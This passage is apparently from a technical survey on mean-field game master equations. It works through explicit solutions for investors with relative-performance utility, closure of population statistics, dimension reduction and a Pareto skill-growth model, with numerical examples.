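A nonlinear function of the mean complicates the finite game more than the mean-field limit. Carmona and colleagues call computing exact equilibria with $N$ players "hopeless" once such a term appears. In the infinite population, if the game is otherwise linear-quadratic, $U$ is still quadratic in $x$ wherever it is smooth. Its coefficients depend on both $t$ and $\bar m$ and solve partial differential equations, as in the game that led to Burgers' equation.

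## Investors who compare their wealth with others'

Some master equations can be solved explicitly even though the game is not linear-quadratic. The main examples come from finance, where a fund manager's pay and promotion can depend on performance against competitors. *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* (Lacker and Zariphopoulou, 2017) studies investors who care about their own wealth and about the average wealth of the others. It extends Gilles-Edouard Espinosa and Nizar Touzi's game with finitely many investors. Investors maximise a utility, so $U$ is now the highest expected utility rather than the lowest expected cost.

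### The game with exponential utility

Each investor divides their wealth between a bond that pays no interest and a stock. The price of investor $i$'s stock follows

$$\frac{dS^i_t}{S^i_t}=\mu_i\,dt+\nu_i\,dB^i_t+\sigma_i\,dW_t .$$

The common noise $W$ moves all stocks, and the individual noise $B^i$ moves only stock $i$. If $\nu_i=0$ and all investors have the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, they are in effect trading a single stock. An investor who holds an amount $\pi_t$ in the stock has wealth

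$$dX_t=\pi_t\,(\mu\,dt+\nu\,dB_t+\sigma\,dW_t).$$

The holding can be larger than the investor's wealth, which means borrowing, or negative, which means selling the stock short.

The investor maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[-\exp\Big(-\frac1\delta\,(X_T-\theta\,\bar m_T)\Big)\right],$$

where $\bar m_T$ is the average final wealth of the population. The risk tolerance $\delta>0$ sets how much risk the investor accepts. The competition weight $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. An investor with $\theta=0$ ignores the others, and one with $\theta=1$ cares only about the gap between their own wealth and the average.

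Robert Merton solved the problem without competition in 1969. The investor holds $\delta\mu/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$ in the stock at all times, whatever their wealth.

### The solution for identical investors

Suppose first that everyone trades the same stock and has the same $\delta$ and $\theta$. If each of the others holds an amount $a$, the average wealth follows $d\bar m_t=a\,(\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t)$. Utility depends only on the relative wealth $Z=X-\theta\bar m$, for which

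$$dZ_t=(\pi_t-\theta a)(\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t).$$

This is the wealth equation of an investor without competitors who holds $p=\pi-\theta a$. For constant $p$ and time left $\tau=T-t$, final relative wealth is normal with mean $Z_t+p\mu\tau$ and variance $p^2\sigma^2\tau$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[-e^{-Z_T/\delta}\big]=-\exp\left(-\frac{Z_t}\delta-\Big(\frac{p\mu}\delta-\frac{p^2\sigma^2}{2\delta^2}\Big)\tau\right).$$

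The inner bracket is largest at $p=\delta\mu/\sigma^2$, where it equals $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$. By Merton's result, no strategy that varies over time does better. The solution is

$$U(t,x,m)=-\exp\left(-\frac{x-\theta\bar m}\delta-\rho\,(T-t)\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

In equilibrium $\pi=a$, so $\pi-\theta\pi=\delta\mu/\sigma^2$ and

$$\pi^*=\frac{\delta\mu}{(1-\theta)\,\sigma^2}.$$

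For example, if $\mu=0.08$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\delta=1$, each investor holds 2 in the stock without competition. With $\theta=0.5$, each holds 4, because an investor who wants a net position of 2 must first match half of everyone else's holding. The net position earns 0.16 a year on average, with a variance of 0.16. Since $\delta=1$, the penalty for risk is half the variance, and subtracting it from the average gain gives $\rho=0.08$.

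### Individual stocks and different investors

Lacker and Zariphopoulou's theorem allows $\delta$, $\theta$, $\mu$, $\nu$ and $\sigma$ to vary between investors. Define the population averages

$$\varphi=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\delta\mu\sigma}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}\right],\qquad \psi=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\theta\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}\right].$$

If both are finite and $\psi<1$, there is exactly one equilibrium with constant holdings:

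$$\pi^*=\frac{\delta\mu+\theta\sigma K}{\sigma^2+\nu^2},\qquad K=\frac{\varphi}{1-\psi}.$$

The first part is Merton's holding, and the second comes from competition. The other investors affect the holding only through $K$, the volatility of average wealth. If the stocks have no common noise, average wealth is predictable and $K=0$, so there is nothing to hedge and everyone holds Merton's portfolio.

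With a single stock, the formula becomes

$$\pi^*=\left(\delta+\frac{\theta\,\bar\delta}{1-\bar\theta}\right)\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar\delta$ and $\bar\theta$ are population averages. In the example, if the average risk tolerance rises from 1 to 2, an investor whose own tolerance is still 1 increases their holding from 4 to 6. An investor with $\theta=0$ continues to hold 2.

There is no equilibrium with constant holdings when $\psi=1$, which happens only if everyone has $\theta=1$ and no stock has individual noise. With a single stock, each investor would want to hold $\delta\mu/\sigma^2$ more than the average holding, but not everyone can be above average. Individual noise restores the equilibrium because a larger holding adds risk that other investors do not share.

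Lacker and Zariphopoulou left open whether other equilibria exist, in which holdings change over time or with wealth. Fu and Zhou (2021), in *Mean Field Portfolio Games in Incomplete Markets*, found that none exist among bounded strategies. For random market parameters, they described the equilibrium by a forward-backward stochastic system, which they could solve when competition is weak. Fu, Su and Zhou (2020), in *Mean Field Exponential Utility Game*, had given a similar description for investors who each trade an individual stock and a common one.

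### An error in the published rate

With individual noise, the rate $\rho$ is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2(\sigma^2+\nu^2)}\Big(\mu+\frac\theta\delta\,\sigma K\Big)^2-\frac\theta\delta\,\mathbb E[\mu\pi^*]-\frac12\Big(\frac{\theta K}\delta\Big)^2 .$$

The last term accounts for the variance of average wealth. Lacker and Zariphopoulou have the term in their proof, but lose it when they insert the equilibrium values. As a result, their formula for a single stock is

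$$\left(1+\Big(\frac{\theta\bar\delta}{\delta(1-\bar\theta)}\Big)^2\right)\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which wrongly depends on competition. With the missing term restored, everything except $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$ cancels, for every investor. In the example the published formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.08. The version that Lacker and Zariphopoulou published in *Mathematical Finance* in 2019 still has the error in both formulas. It does not affect the equilibrium holdings.

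Competition does change $\rho$ when the stocks have individual noise. For identical investors, the corrected formula reduces to

$$\rho=\frac{\mu^2\big[(1-\theta)^2\sigma^2+(1-2\theta)\,\nu^2\big]}{2\big[(1-\theta)\sigma^2+\nu^2\big]^2}.$$

The table holds $\mu=0.08$, $\delta=1$, $\theta=0.5$ and the total variance $\sigma^2+\nu^2=0.04$ fixed, and varies how much of that variance is common. Without competition, $\rho$ would be 0.08 in every row.

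| Common share of variance | Stock holding | Correct $\rho$ | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Utility grows more slowly when the noise is individual because rivals earn returns on stocks that the investor cannot buy. These returns raise average wealth in a way that the investor cannot match by trading.

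### Copying the average

With a single stock, an investor can reproduce the average exactly, which gives a quick check on $\rho$. The investor uses $\theta\bar m$ of their wealth to hold $\theta$ times the average portfolio. At time $T$ this holding is worth $\theta\bar m_T$, which cancels the comparison with the others. Investing the remaining $x-\theta\bar m$ is then Merton's problem without competition, for which the rate is $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

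Bäuerle and Göll (2021) build a general theory on this idea in *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments*. They assume that all investors can trade in the same market and that it offers no riskless profits. Prices may jump, and the utility functions need only be continuous and increasing. Today's price of a rival's final wealth equals the rival's current wealth, however the rival trades. Each investor can therefore hedge the rivals' average at a known cost and solve an ordinary one-person problem with the remaining capital.

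The equilibrium strategies then follow from a system of linear equations. If each one-person problem has a unique solution, the equilibrium is unique too, which partly answers the question Lacker and Zariphopoulou left open. The equilibrium is also efficient. The best utility an investor can reach does not depend on how the others trade, so no coordinated plan could make anyone better off.

The argument also helps to explain the case $\theta=1$. Bäuerle and Göll divide the combined wealth of the $n-1$ rivals by $n$, so the total weight on the rivals is slightly below 1 and an equilibrium exists for every $n$. But if the investors are identical and have exponential utility, each holds $n\,\delta\mu/\sigma^2$. In the example, this is 200 for a hundred investors, and it grows without bound as $n$ increases.

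Some utility functions require relative wealth to stay positive. An investor's initial capital must then exceed $\theta$ times the rivals' average, so richer investors can put more weight on the comparison.

### Two equations instead of one

In the master equation in the earlier sections, the common noise has a fixed strength. Here, an investor chooses how much common noise to take on, because with a holding of $\pi_t$ the noise in their wealth is $\sigma\pi_t\,dW_t$. The holding therefore also multiplies second derivatives of $U$, including the mixed derivative in $x$ and $m$.

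Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2024), in *Mean field games with unbounded controlled common noise in portfolio management*, derived the equations for a single stock. Write $\pi(x)$ for the equilibrium holding $\pi^*(t,x,m)$ and $D_mU(z)$ for $D_mU(t,x,m,z)$. The master equation is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\partial_tU+\mu\,\pi(x)\,\partial_xU+\tfrac12\sigma^2\pi(x)^2\,\partial^2_{xx}U+\mu\int\pi(z)D_mU(z)\,dm(z)\\
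&\quad+\sigma^2\pi(x)\int\pi(z)\,\partial_xD_mU(z)\,dm(z)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\int\pi(z)^2\,\partial_zD_mU(z)\,dm(z)\\
&\quad+\tfrac12\sigma^2\iint\pi(z)\pi(z')\,D^2_{mm}U(z,z')\,dm(z)\,dm(z')=0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The investor at $x$ chooses $\pi(x)$ to maximise the terms that contain it, while taking the other holdings as given. This leads to the second equation:

$$\pi(x)\,\partial^2_{xx}U+\int\pi(z)\,\partial_xD_mU(z)\,dm(z)=-\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\partial_xU .$$

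In the standard theory, $D_xU$ at $x$ determines the optimal control there, and one can substitute that control into the master equation. In this problem, the best holding at $x$ depends on everyone else's holdings at the same moment, so the second equation is an integral equation for the whole function $\pi$ and must be solved together with the first.

The existence theorems in earlier sections do not cover this pair because they assume that players do not control the noise. Holdings are also unbounded, and exponential utility is not Lipschitz.

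The exponential solution provides a second check on $\rho$. It has

$$\partial_tU=\rho U,\quad \partial_xU=-\frac U\delta,\quad D_mU=\frac{\theta U}\delta,\quad \partial^2_{xx}U=\frac U{\delta^2},\quad \partial_xD_mU=-\frac{\theta U}{\delta^2},\quad D^2_{mm}U=\frac{\theta^2U}{\delta^2}.$$

For a constant holding $\pi$, the second equation gives $(1-\theta)\pi=\delta\mu/\sigma^2$, which is the equilibrium found above. The master equation becomes

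$$U\left[\rho-\frac{\mu(1-\theta)\pi}\delta+\frac{\sigma^2(1-\theta)^2\pi^2}{2\delta^2}\right]=U\left[\rho-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=0 .$$

So $\rho=\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$, as before. With the published rate, the left-hand side in the example would be $0.08\,U$ instead of zero. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou obtain the correct rate as a special case of their general solution. They also show that the same $U$ and the same holdings are exact in the game with $N$ identical investors.

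Their 2024 paper omits the term with $\partial_zD_mU$. That term is zero when $U$ depends on $m$ only through the mean, because $D_mU$ is then the same at every $z$. Their 2026 paper, *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* (Souganidis and Zariphopoulou), includes the term, which the next example requires.

### Power utility and the geometric mean

Under exponential utility, investors hold the same amount of stock whether they are rich or poor, and their wealth can become negative. Power utility avoids both. Lacker and Zariphopoulou let $\pi$ be the fraction of wealth in the stock and replace the mean by the geometric mean

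$$g(m)=\exp\left(\int\log z\,dm(z)\right).$$

The utility of final wealth is

$$\frac1q\left(\frac{X_T}{g(m_T)^\theta}\right)^q,\qquad q=1-\frac1\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is relative risk tolerance, and a logarithm replaces the power when $\delta=1$. The geometric mean keeps the problem tractable because it follows a geometric Brownian motion, as each investor's wealth does, if everyone invests a constant fraction of their wealth. The ordinary mean generally does not follow one.

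With $\varphi$ as before and $\psi=\mathbb E[\theta(\delta-1)\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)]$, the unique equilibrium with constant fractions is

$$\pi^*=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}\left(\delta\mu-\theta(\delta-1)\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi}{1+\psi}\right).$$

It exists even if everyone has $\theta=1$, because $1+\psi$ is always positive. For identical investors and a single stock,

$$\pi^*=\frac{\delta\mu}{[1+\theta(\delta-1)]\,\sigma^2},\qquad U(t,x,m)=\frac1q\left(\frac{x}{g(m)^\theta}\right)^q e^{q\lambda(T-t)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{(1-\theta)\,\delta\mu^2}{2[1+\theta(\delta-1)]\,\sigma^2}.$$

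This $U$ satisfies the pair of equations above, where an investor with wealth $z$ holds $z\pi^*$. The Lions derivative of $\log g$ at $z$ is $1/z$, so $D_mU$ varies with $z$ and the term with $\partial_zD_mU$ is not zero. The rate in Lacker and Zariphopoulou's 2017 proof for the power-utility mean-field game is also wrong. It is four times Merton's when $\theta=0$ and $\delta=2$. Their formula for $n$ investors is correct and gives the $\lambda$ above as $n$ grows.

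For $\mu=0.08$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\theta=0.5$, competition has these effects:

| $\delta$ | Fraction without competition | Fraction with it | $\lambda$ without | $\lambda$ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 0.160 | 0.053 |

Competition makes cautious investors take more risk and bold investors take less. With logarithmic utility, competition has no effect on behaviour, because $\log(X_T/g^\theta)=\log X_T-\theta\log g$ and the investor cannot influence the second term. The rate falls in all three cases because $g(m_T)$ tends to grow as the others invest.

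When investors differ, some may sell the stock short. In a population with an average $\delta$ of 2 and an average $\theta$ of 0.2, uncorrelated with each other, an investor with $\delta=4$ and $\theta=1$ chooses a fraction of $-2$. Lacker and Zariphopoulou explain that when most rivals hold a lot of stock, a competitive investor can bet on outperforming them if the price falls.

### General utility functions

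Souganidis and Zariphopoulou's 2024 paper replaces the exponential by a general utility $J$. Wealth may be negative, everyone trades one stock, and the investor maximises the expected value of

$$J\big(X_T-C(\bar m_T)\big).$$

The coupling function $C$ equals $\theta\bar m_T$ in the exponential game. $J$ must be smooth, increasing and strictly concave, and its risk tolerance $-J'/J''$ must be Lipschitz and stay above a positive constant. The slope of $C$ must stay below 1 by a fixed margin.

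Let $u(t,x)$ be the highest expected utility without competition. If $C(\bar m)=\theta\bar m$ with $0<\theta<1$, the solution is

$$U(t,x,m)=u(t,\,x-\theta\bar m).$$

With $r=-\partial_xu/\partial^2_{xx}u$, the risk tolerance at time $t$, the equilibrium holding is

$$\pi^*(t,x,m)=\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\left[r(t,x-\theta\bar m)+\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\int r(t,z-\theta\bar m)\,dm(z)\right].$$

Although $U$ depends on $m$ only through the mean, the holdings depend on the whole distribution. Suppose the final risk tolerance is $\sqrt{x^2+1}$, so that $r(t,x)=\sqrt{x^2+e^{(\mu/\sigma)^2(T-t)}}$. Take $\mu/\sigma^2=2$ and $\theta=0.5$, shortly before the final date. If everyone has wealth 2, each investor holds about 5.7 in the stock. If half the investors have nothing and half have 4, the average wealth is still 2, but an investor with wealth 2 would hold about 7.4. An investor with nothing tolerates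 as much risk as one with 2, but an investor with 4 tolerates more than twice as much. The average holding is therefore higher, and an investor with wealth 2 has to hold more stock to keep up with the others.

The formula for $U$ is exact for every finite number of investors if $\bar m$ is the average over the others. The holdings differ from their limit by an amount of order $1/N$.

### A nonlinear comparison with the average

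If $C$ is nonlinear, the solution has the form $U=u(t,x-f)$, where $f$ is the price at time $t$ of the final amount $C(\bar m_T)$. An investor can use $f$ to reproduce $C(\bar m_T)$ and invest the remaining $x-f$ as if there were no competition. Finding $f$ is difficult because $C(\bar m_T)$ depends on how everyone trades, which depends on $f$.

For exponential utility, one can find $f$ by following the average of $x-f$, which is $w=\bar m-f$. This money is invested as in Merton's problem, so $\delta\mu/\sigma^2$ of it is in the stock. At the final date $w_T=\bar m_T-C(\bar m_T)$. Write $h_T$ for the inverse of the function $z-C(z)$, so that $\bar m_T=h_T(w_T)$. Current average wealth is the price of final average wealth, and one can compute prices as expected values by pretending that the stock has no drift. With $Y$ a standard normal variable, this gives

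$$\bar m=h(t,w)=\mathbb E\left[h_T\Big(w+\frac{\delta\mu}\sigma\sqrt{T-t}\;Y\Big)\right],\qquad f=\bar m-w .$$

Souganidis and Zariphopoulou obtain this solution from a heat equation. It is explicit except that finding $w$ requires inverting $h$.

For example, let $h_T(w)=2w+\tfrac12\sin w$. The slope of $C$, which plays the role of $\theta$, then varies between $1/3$ and $3/5$ as the average changes. The expectation is

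$$h(t,w)=2w+\tfrac12e^{-(\delta\mu/\sigma)^2(T-t)/2}\sin w,$$

and the equilibrium holding is $\delta\mu/\sigma^2$ times its derivative in $w$. With $\mu=0.08$, $\sigma=0.2$, $\delta=1$ and a year left, each investor holds 4.92 when average wealth is zero and 3.08 when it is $2\pi\approx6.28$.

For other utilities, the same argument gives an equation for the number $f$. Let $X^{v}_T$ be the final wealth of an investor without competitors who starts with $v$, and let $\mathbb E_0$ be an expectation computed as if the stock had no drift. Then

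$$\bar m=\mathbb E_0\left[h_T\Big(\int X^{\,z-f}_T\,dm(z)\Big)\right].$$

The right-hand side falls as $f$ rises, so at most one $f$ satisfies the equation. That $f$ generally depends on the whole distribution, even though $C$ depends only on the mean.

The proof of the general theorem in the 2024 paper by Souganidis and Zariphopoulou has a gap. The equation for $f$ contains an average over all of $m$, but the proof differentiates $f$ as if it depended on $m$ only through the mean $\bar m$. The gap does not affect the two cases that the paper works out, exponential utility and linear $C$, because $f$ does depend only on the mean in those cases.

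### A stock with an unknown drift

In Souganidis and Zariphopoulou's paper of May 2026, $C$ may depend on the whole distribution, and the stock has volatility 1 and a drift $\Theta$, a random number that investors cannot observe. They can work out $Y_t=\Theta t+B_t$ from the price, where $B$ is a Brownian motion that drives the price. From $Y_t$ they compute the best estimate $b(t,Y_t)$ of the drift. For instance, if $\Theta$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the estimate starts at 0.40 and rises to about 0.42 if $Y=1$ after one year.

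Investors therefore have a second state variable, the current value $y$ of $Y$, which is the same for everyone. It satisfies

$$dY_t=b(t,Y_t)\,dt+dW_t,$$

where $W$ is the part of the price movement that the estimate did not predict. The value without competition is now $u(t,x,y)$, and the corresponding holding is

$$a^*(t,x,y)=-\frac{b\,\partial_xu+\partial^2_{xy}u}{\partial^2_{xx}u}.$$

The two equations for the game gain derivatives in $y$, and their solution is

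$$U(t,x,y,m)=u\big(t,\;x-f(t,y,m),\;y\big).$$

With $\pi(z)$ as the equilibrium holding at wealth $z$, the function $f$ solves

$$\begin{aligned}
&\partial_tf+\tfrac12\partial^2_{yy}f+\int\pi(z)\,\partial_yD_mf(z)\,dm(z)+\tfrac12\int\pi(z)^2\,\partial_zD_mf(z)\,dm(z)\\
&\quad+\tfrac12\iint\pi(z)\pi(z')\,D^2_{mm}f(z,z')\,dm(z)\,dm(z')=0,\qquad f(T,y,m)=C(m),
\end{aligned}$$

and the holdings satisfy

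$$\pi(x)=a^*(t,x-f,y)+\partial_yf+\int\pi(z)D_mf(z)\,dm(z).$$

The first part of the holding invests the money left after setting $f$ aside. The other two parts reproduce the final amount $C(m_T)$, whose price changes with the estimate of the drift and the other investors' wealth.

How explicit $f$ is depends on the utility and the coupling:

| Utility | Coupling $C$ | What is known about $f$ |
|---|---|---|
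| General | $\theta\bar m$, with $0<\theta<1$ | $f=\theta\bar m$ |
| Exponential | Nonlinear function of the mean | A heat equation and one inversion give $f$ |
| Exponential | Function of the whole distribution | $f$ solves an equation that no longer involves $u$ |
| General | Any other | $f$ solves the equation above, which may lack a smooth solution |

In the first row, $u$ itself is explicit only for some utilities. With $J(x)=-e^{-x}$, it is $-e^{-x+k(t,y)}$, where

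$$\partial_tk+\tfrac12\partial^2_{yy}k=\tfrac12b^2,\qquad k(T,y)=0 .$$

If $C=\theta\bar m$ as well, each investor holds $(b+\partial_yk)/(1-\theta)$. Since $b$ is positive and increases with $y$, $\partial_yk$ is negative, so investors hold less than they would if they were certain the drift was $b$. A fall in the price costs them money and also lowers their estimate of future returns, which makes the stock riskier for them.

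The third row simplifies because investors with exponential utility all hold the same amount of stock. They therefore all gain or lose the same amount, and the distribution of wealth shifts without changing shape. For a given shape, $C$ depends only on the mean, and the method of the second row applies whenever $C$, as a function of the mean, meets the same conditions. For example, if $C(m)$ is $\theta\bar m$ plus a multiple of the variance, then $f=C(m)$ at all times, because the variance never changes.

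In the last row, Souganidis and Zariphopoulou prove that $U$ solves the pair of equations, assuming that $f$ is smooth. The case of general utilities that require positive wealth is also open. If investors still subtract $C(m_T)$ from their wealth, Souganidis and Zariphopoulou expect the same formula to hold, but only for investors with $x\ge f(t,y,m)$. This boundary moves as the others trade, and finding it requires solving for $f$.

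## What the solvable cases share, and how the others are approximated

In nearly every solution above, $U$ depends on the population only through a single number. This is the mean in the emissions and interbank lending games, and the geometric mean for investors with power utility. The costs in these games depend on $m$ only through that number. For $U$ to do the same, the number's current value must also be enough to predict its later values, because players care about the future.

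### When a few statistics are enough

Choose functions $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$ and describe the population by the averages $s_j=\int\varphi_j(y)\,dm(y)$. The function $y$ gives the mean, and adding $y^2$ gives the variance too. Suppose that $F$ and $G$ depend on $m$ only through $s$, and try $U(t,x,m)=v(t,x,s)$. The Lions derivative of $s_j$ is $D\varphi_j(y)$. Without common noise, the two population terms of the master equation therefore combine into $-b\cdot\partial_sv$, where

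$$b_j=\int\Big[\Delta\varphi_j(y)-D\varphi_j(y)\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xv(t,y,s)\big)\Big]dm(y)$$

is the rate at which $s_j$ changes when everybody plays optimally. If $b$ depends only on $t$ and $s$, the master equation becomes

$$-\partial_tv-\Delta_xv+H(x,D_xv)-b(t,s)\cdot\partial_sv=F(x,s),\qquad v(T,x,s)=G(x,s).$$

This is an equation in finitely many variables. The statistics are then said to close.

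Closure requires any two populations with the same $s$ to have the same $b$. An average over $m$ depends only on the averages of the $\varphi_k$ if the integrand is itself a combination of the $\varphi_k$ and a constant. The test is therefore

$$\Delta\varphi_j-D\varphi_j\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xv(t,y,s)\big)=c_j(t,s)+\sum_kA_{jk}(t,s)\,\varphi_k(y).$$

For the mean, the test requires the optimal velocity to be affine in $y$, as it is in linear-quadratic games. If common noise shifts everyone equally, the average of $D\varphi_j$ must also be a function of $s$, which the mean satisfies because $D\varphi=1$.

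Closure is sufficient but not necessary. In the investment game with a general utility function and a linear comparison, the mean does not follow a closed equation, but $U$ still depends on the distribution only through its mean because investors can hedge the mean's movements.

### A mean that does not close

Change the emissions game so that a firm pays the penalty $\tfrac12x^2$ only if its final emissions are positive, and remove the noise. With $\tau$ units of time left, a firm with positive emissions still changes them at speed $-x/(1+\tau)$, but the other firms now do nothing. The velocity has a kink at zero, so the mean fails the test. Let $P$ be the average of $\max(y,0)$ over all firms and $N$ the average of $\max(-y,0)$, so that $\bar m=P-N$. Then

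$$U(t,x,m)=\frac{\max(x,0)^2}{2(1+\tau)}+k\left(\frac{P}{1+\tau}-N\right).$$

With $k=1$ and $\tau=1$, if every firm is at zero, the final average is zero. If half the firms are at $10$ and half at $-10$, today's mean is still zero, but the final average is $-2.5$ because only the firms at $10$ move. The value for a firm at zero differs by $2.5$ between the two populations.

Using both $P$ and $N$ restores closure, because the rate of change of each depends only on its own value. Idiosyncratic noise breaks closure again by making firms cross zero at random, so that the rate of change of $P$ depends on how many firms are close to zero. Predicting that number requires more detail about the distribution, and so on.

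This particular game is still manageable because no firm's behaviour depends on the others. With noise,

$$U(t,x,m)=w(t,x)+k\int\psi(t,y)\,dm(y),$$

where $w$ is a firm's expected cost without the damage and $\psi(t,y)$ is the expected final emissions of a firm now at $y$. Both solve equations in $t$ and one real variable. If the penalty rate also rose with average emissions, firms would respond to the population, and $\psi$ would depend on $m$ as well.

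### Reducing the player's own state

Lasry, Lions and Seeger (2021), in *Dimension reduction techniques in deterministic mean field games*, look for games in which the same functions describe both the population and the player. With a single function $\varphi$, their conditions are

$$G(x,m)=\varphi(x)\,g(s),\qquad H\big(x,m,D\varphi(x)\,\psi\big)=\varphi(x)\,h(s,\psi)\quad\text{for every number }\psi .$$

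The solution is then $U=\varphi(x)\,u(t,s)$, where

$$-\partial_tu+h(s,u)+s\,\partial_uh(s,u)\,\partial_su=0,\qquad u(T,s)=g(s).$$

This equation contains neither $m$ nor $x$. It has a smooth solution for every horizon if $g$ and $h$ satisfy suitable monotonicity conditions.

The method covers some costs of higher degree than two. Suppose that moving costs $\tfrac14\alpha^4$, the final cost is $\tfrac14x^4g(s)$ with $s=\int\tfrac14y^4dm$, and there is no noise. Then $H=\tfrac34|p|^{4/3}$. The gradient of $\tfrac14x^4u$ is $x^3u$, and raising it to the power $\tfrac43$ gives a multiple of $x^4$ again. The optimal velocity is $-u^{1/3}x$, and $u$ satisfies

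$$-\partial_tu+3u^{4/3}+4s\,u^{1/3}\,\partial_su=0 .$$

If players expect the final value of $g$ to be $\gamma$, each of them divides their distance from the origin by $1+\tau\gamma^{1/3}$. In equilibrium

$$\gamma=g\left(\frac{s}{(1+\tau\gamma^{1/3})^4}\right),\qquad u=\frac{1}{(\gamma^{-1/3}+\tau)^3}.$$

If $g$ is increasing, the equation for $\gamma$ has one solution. For example, with $g(s)=s$, $s=16$ and one unit of time left, $\gamma=1$ and every player halves their distance from the origin. The result is the same whether all players are 2.83 from the origin or a quarter are at 4 and the rest at the origin, since $s=16$ in both cases. With quadratic moving costs, the same final cost would not reduce in this way.

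Lasry and colleagues also treat quadratic moving costs with a running cost

$$f_0(s)+x f_1(s)+\tfrac12x^2f_2(s),$$

where $s$ consists of the mean and half the second moment. Here $U=u_0+u_1x+\tfrac12u_2x^2$, and the three coefficients are functions of time and the two statistics. A monotonicity condition on $f$ ensures that they exist for every horizon.

These reductions usually fail when there is noise. In the quartic game, noise introduces the second derivative of $\tfrac14x^4$, which is $3x^2$ and not a multiple of $x^4$. When the noise is weak, an approximation can still use few variables. Lasry and colleagues prove this for a game with finitely many states in which a common shock rearranges the players at random times. They show that the solution is close to an expansion in the strength of the noise, and that this expansion has the reduced form.

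### Three grades of closed form

People use "closed form" for solutions that leave very different amounts of work.

| Left to solve | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Emissions, interbank lending, identical investors with exponential or power utility | A formula may stop being valid at some horizon |
| Ordinary differential equations | Most other linear-quadratic games | A coefficient can become infinite |
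| A partial differential equation in a few variables | The game that leads to Burgers' equation, quadratic games with nonlinear dependence on the mean | The solution can develop jumps, and each new variable multiplies the size of a grid |

An explicit formula shows how the value depends on each parameter. Ordinary differential equations must be solved again for every set of parameters. Solving a partial differential equation on a grid is practical only if it has at most about three or four variables.

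Games with finitely many states always reach the last grade, since the shares of the population in $K-1$ of the $K$ states determine the remaining one. With two states, a single share is enough. *Master Equations for Finite State Mean Field Games with Nonlinear Activations* (Gao, Li and Liu, 2023) gives explicit solutions for several two-state examples, including one in which the population must reach a prescribed final distribution.

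### A formula for one family of distributions

A game can also have an explicit solution that holds only for special distributions. Carmona and Delarue find one in a version of a growth model by Olivier Guéant, Lasry and Lions. The state $x>0$ can be read as a worker's skill. It follows $dX_t=\alpha_t\,dt+\sigma X_t\,dW_t$, where all the noise is common and $\alpha\ge0$. Workers maximise a reward that accrues at the rate

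$$c\,\frac{x^a}{m(x)^b}-\frac Ep\,\frac{\alpha^p}{m([x,\infty))^b},\qquad p>1 .$$

Here $m(x)$ is the density of workers at skill level $x$, and $m([x,\infty))$ is the share with skill at least $x$. Wages are higher at skill levels where workers are scarce, and learning costs more when few workers are ahead.

No finite list of averages determines the density at every point, so the closure argument does not apply. But suppose that skills have a Pareto distribution with lowest value $q$ and exponent $k$, whose density is $kq^k/x^{k+1}$ for $x\ge q$. If everyone chooses $\alpha=\gamma x$, the same random factor multiplies every skill. The distribution stays Pareto with the same $k$, and only $q$ changes:

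$$dq_t=\gamma q_t\,dt+\sigma q_t\,dW_t .$$

On this family, $U$ becomes a function of $t$, $x$ and $q$. If $a+b=p$, the solution is

$$U=B\,\frac{x^{p+bk}}{q^{bk}},\qquad B=\frac{E\gamma^{p-1}}{p+bk},$$

and the growth rate $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\frac{bk-p(p-1)}{p(p+bk)}\,E\gamma^p=\frac c{k^b}+\frac{\sigma^2p(p-1)}{2(p+bk)}\,E\gamma^{p-1}.$$

This has exactly one positive solution if $bk>p(p-1)$, and none otherwise. For example, if $p=2$, $a=1.5$, $b=0.5$, $k=6$, $E=1$, $c=0.000196$ and $\sigma=0.1$, then $\gamma=0.04$ and $U=0.008\,x^5/q^3$. Without noise, $\gamma$ would be about $0.028$. Noise raises effort because $U$ is convex when a worker's skill and everyone else's rise in proportion.

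A worker who learns too slowly can fall below $q$, where the density is zero. Carmona and Delarue change the formula below $q$ and argue as if workers were minimising a cost. Since workers maximise, the proof needs an upper bound on what they can earn, and the original formula already provides one. Below $q$, a worker earns nothing from scarcity and has a higher learning cost than in the formula, so learning too slowly is not profitable.

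The final payoff also has to equal $U$, which is artificial. An infinite horizon with a sufficiently high discount rate removes this assumption. With a discount rate of 5%, the growth rate in the example is about $0.009$.

The formula leaves $U$ undetermined for every population that is not Pareto. It gives the effect of raising all other workers' skills by 1%, which lowers a worker's value by about 3% in the example. In terms of the Lions derivative, this determines the single number

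$$\int y\,D_mU(t,x,m,y)\,dm(y)=-bk\,U,$$

and not $D_mU$ at each $y$. If a training programme raised the skills of only the lowest-skilled tenth, the population would leave the Pareto family, and the formula could not give the new value. Nor does it show whether the population would return to a Pareto distribution, or whether the same starting point has other equilibria. One also cannot compare it directly with a finite game, because the rewards require a density.

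### Households and aggregate shocks

Economists mostly encounter the master equation in models without such formulas. Their standard test case is Krusell and Smith's 1998 model. Households move in and out of employment, save, and cannot borrow beyond a limit. Firms rent the households' total savings $K$ as capital, and a common shock changes productivity. Wages and interest rates depend on the distribution only through $K$, so mean wealth seems to be a sufficient statistic.

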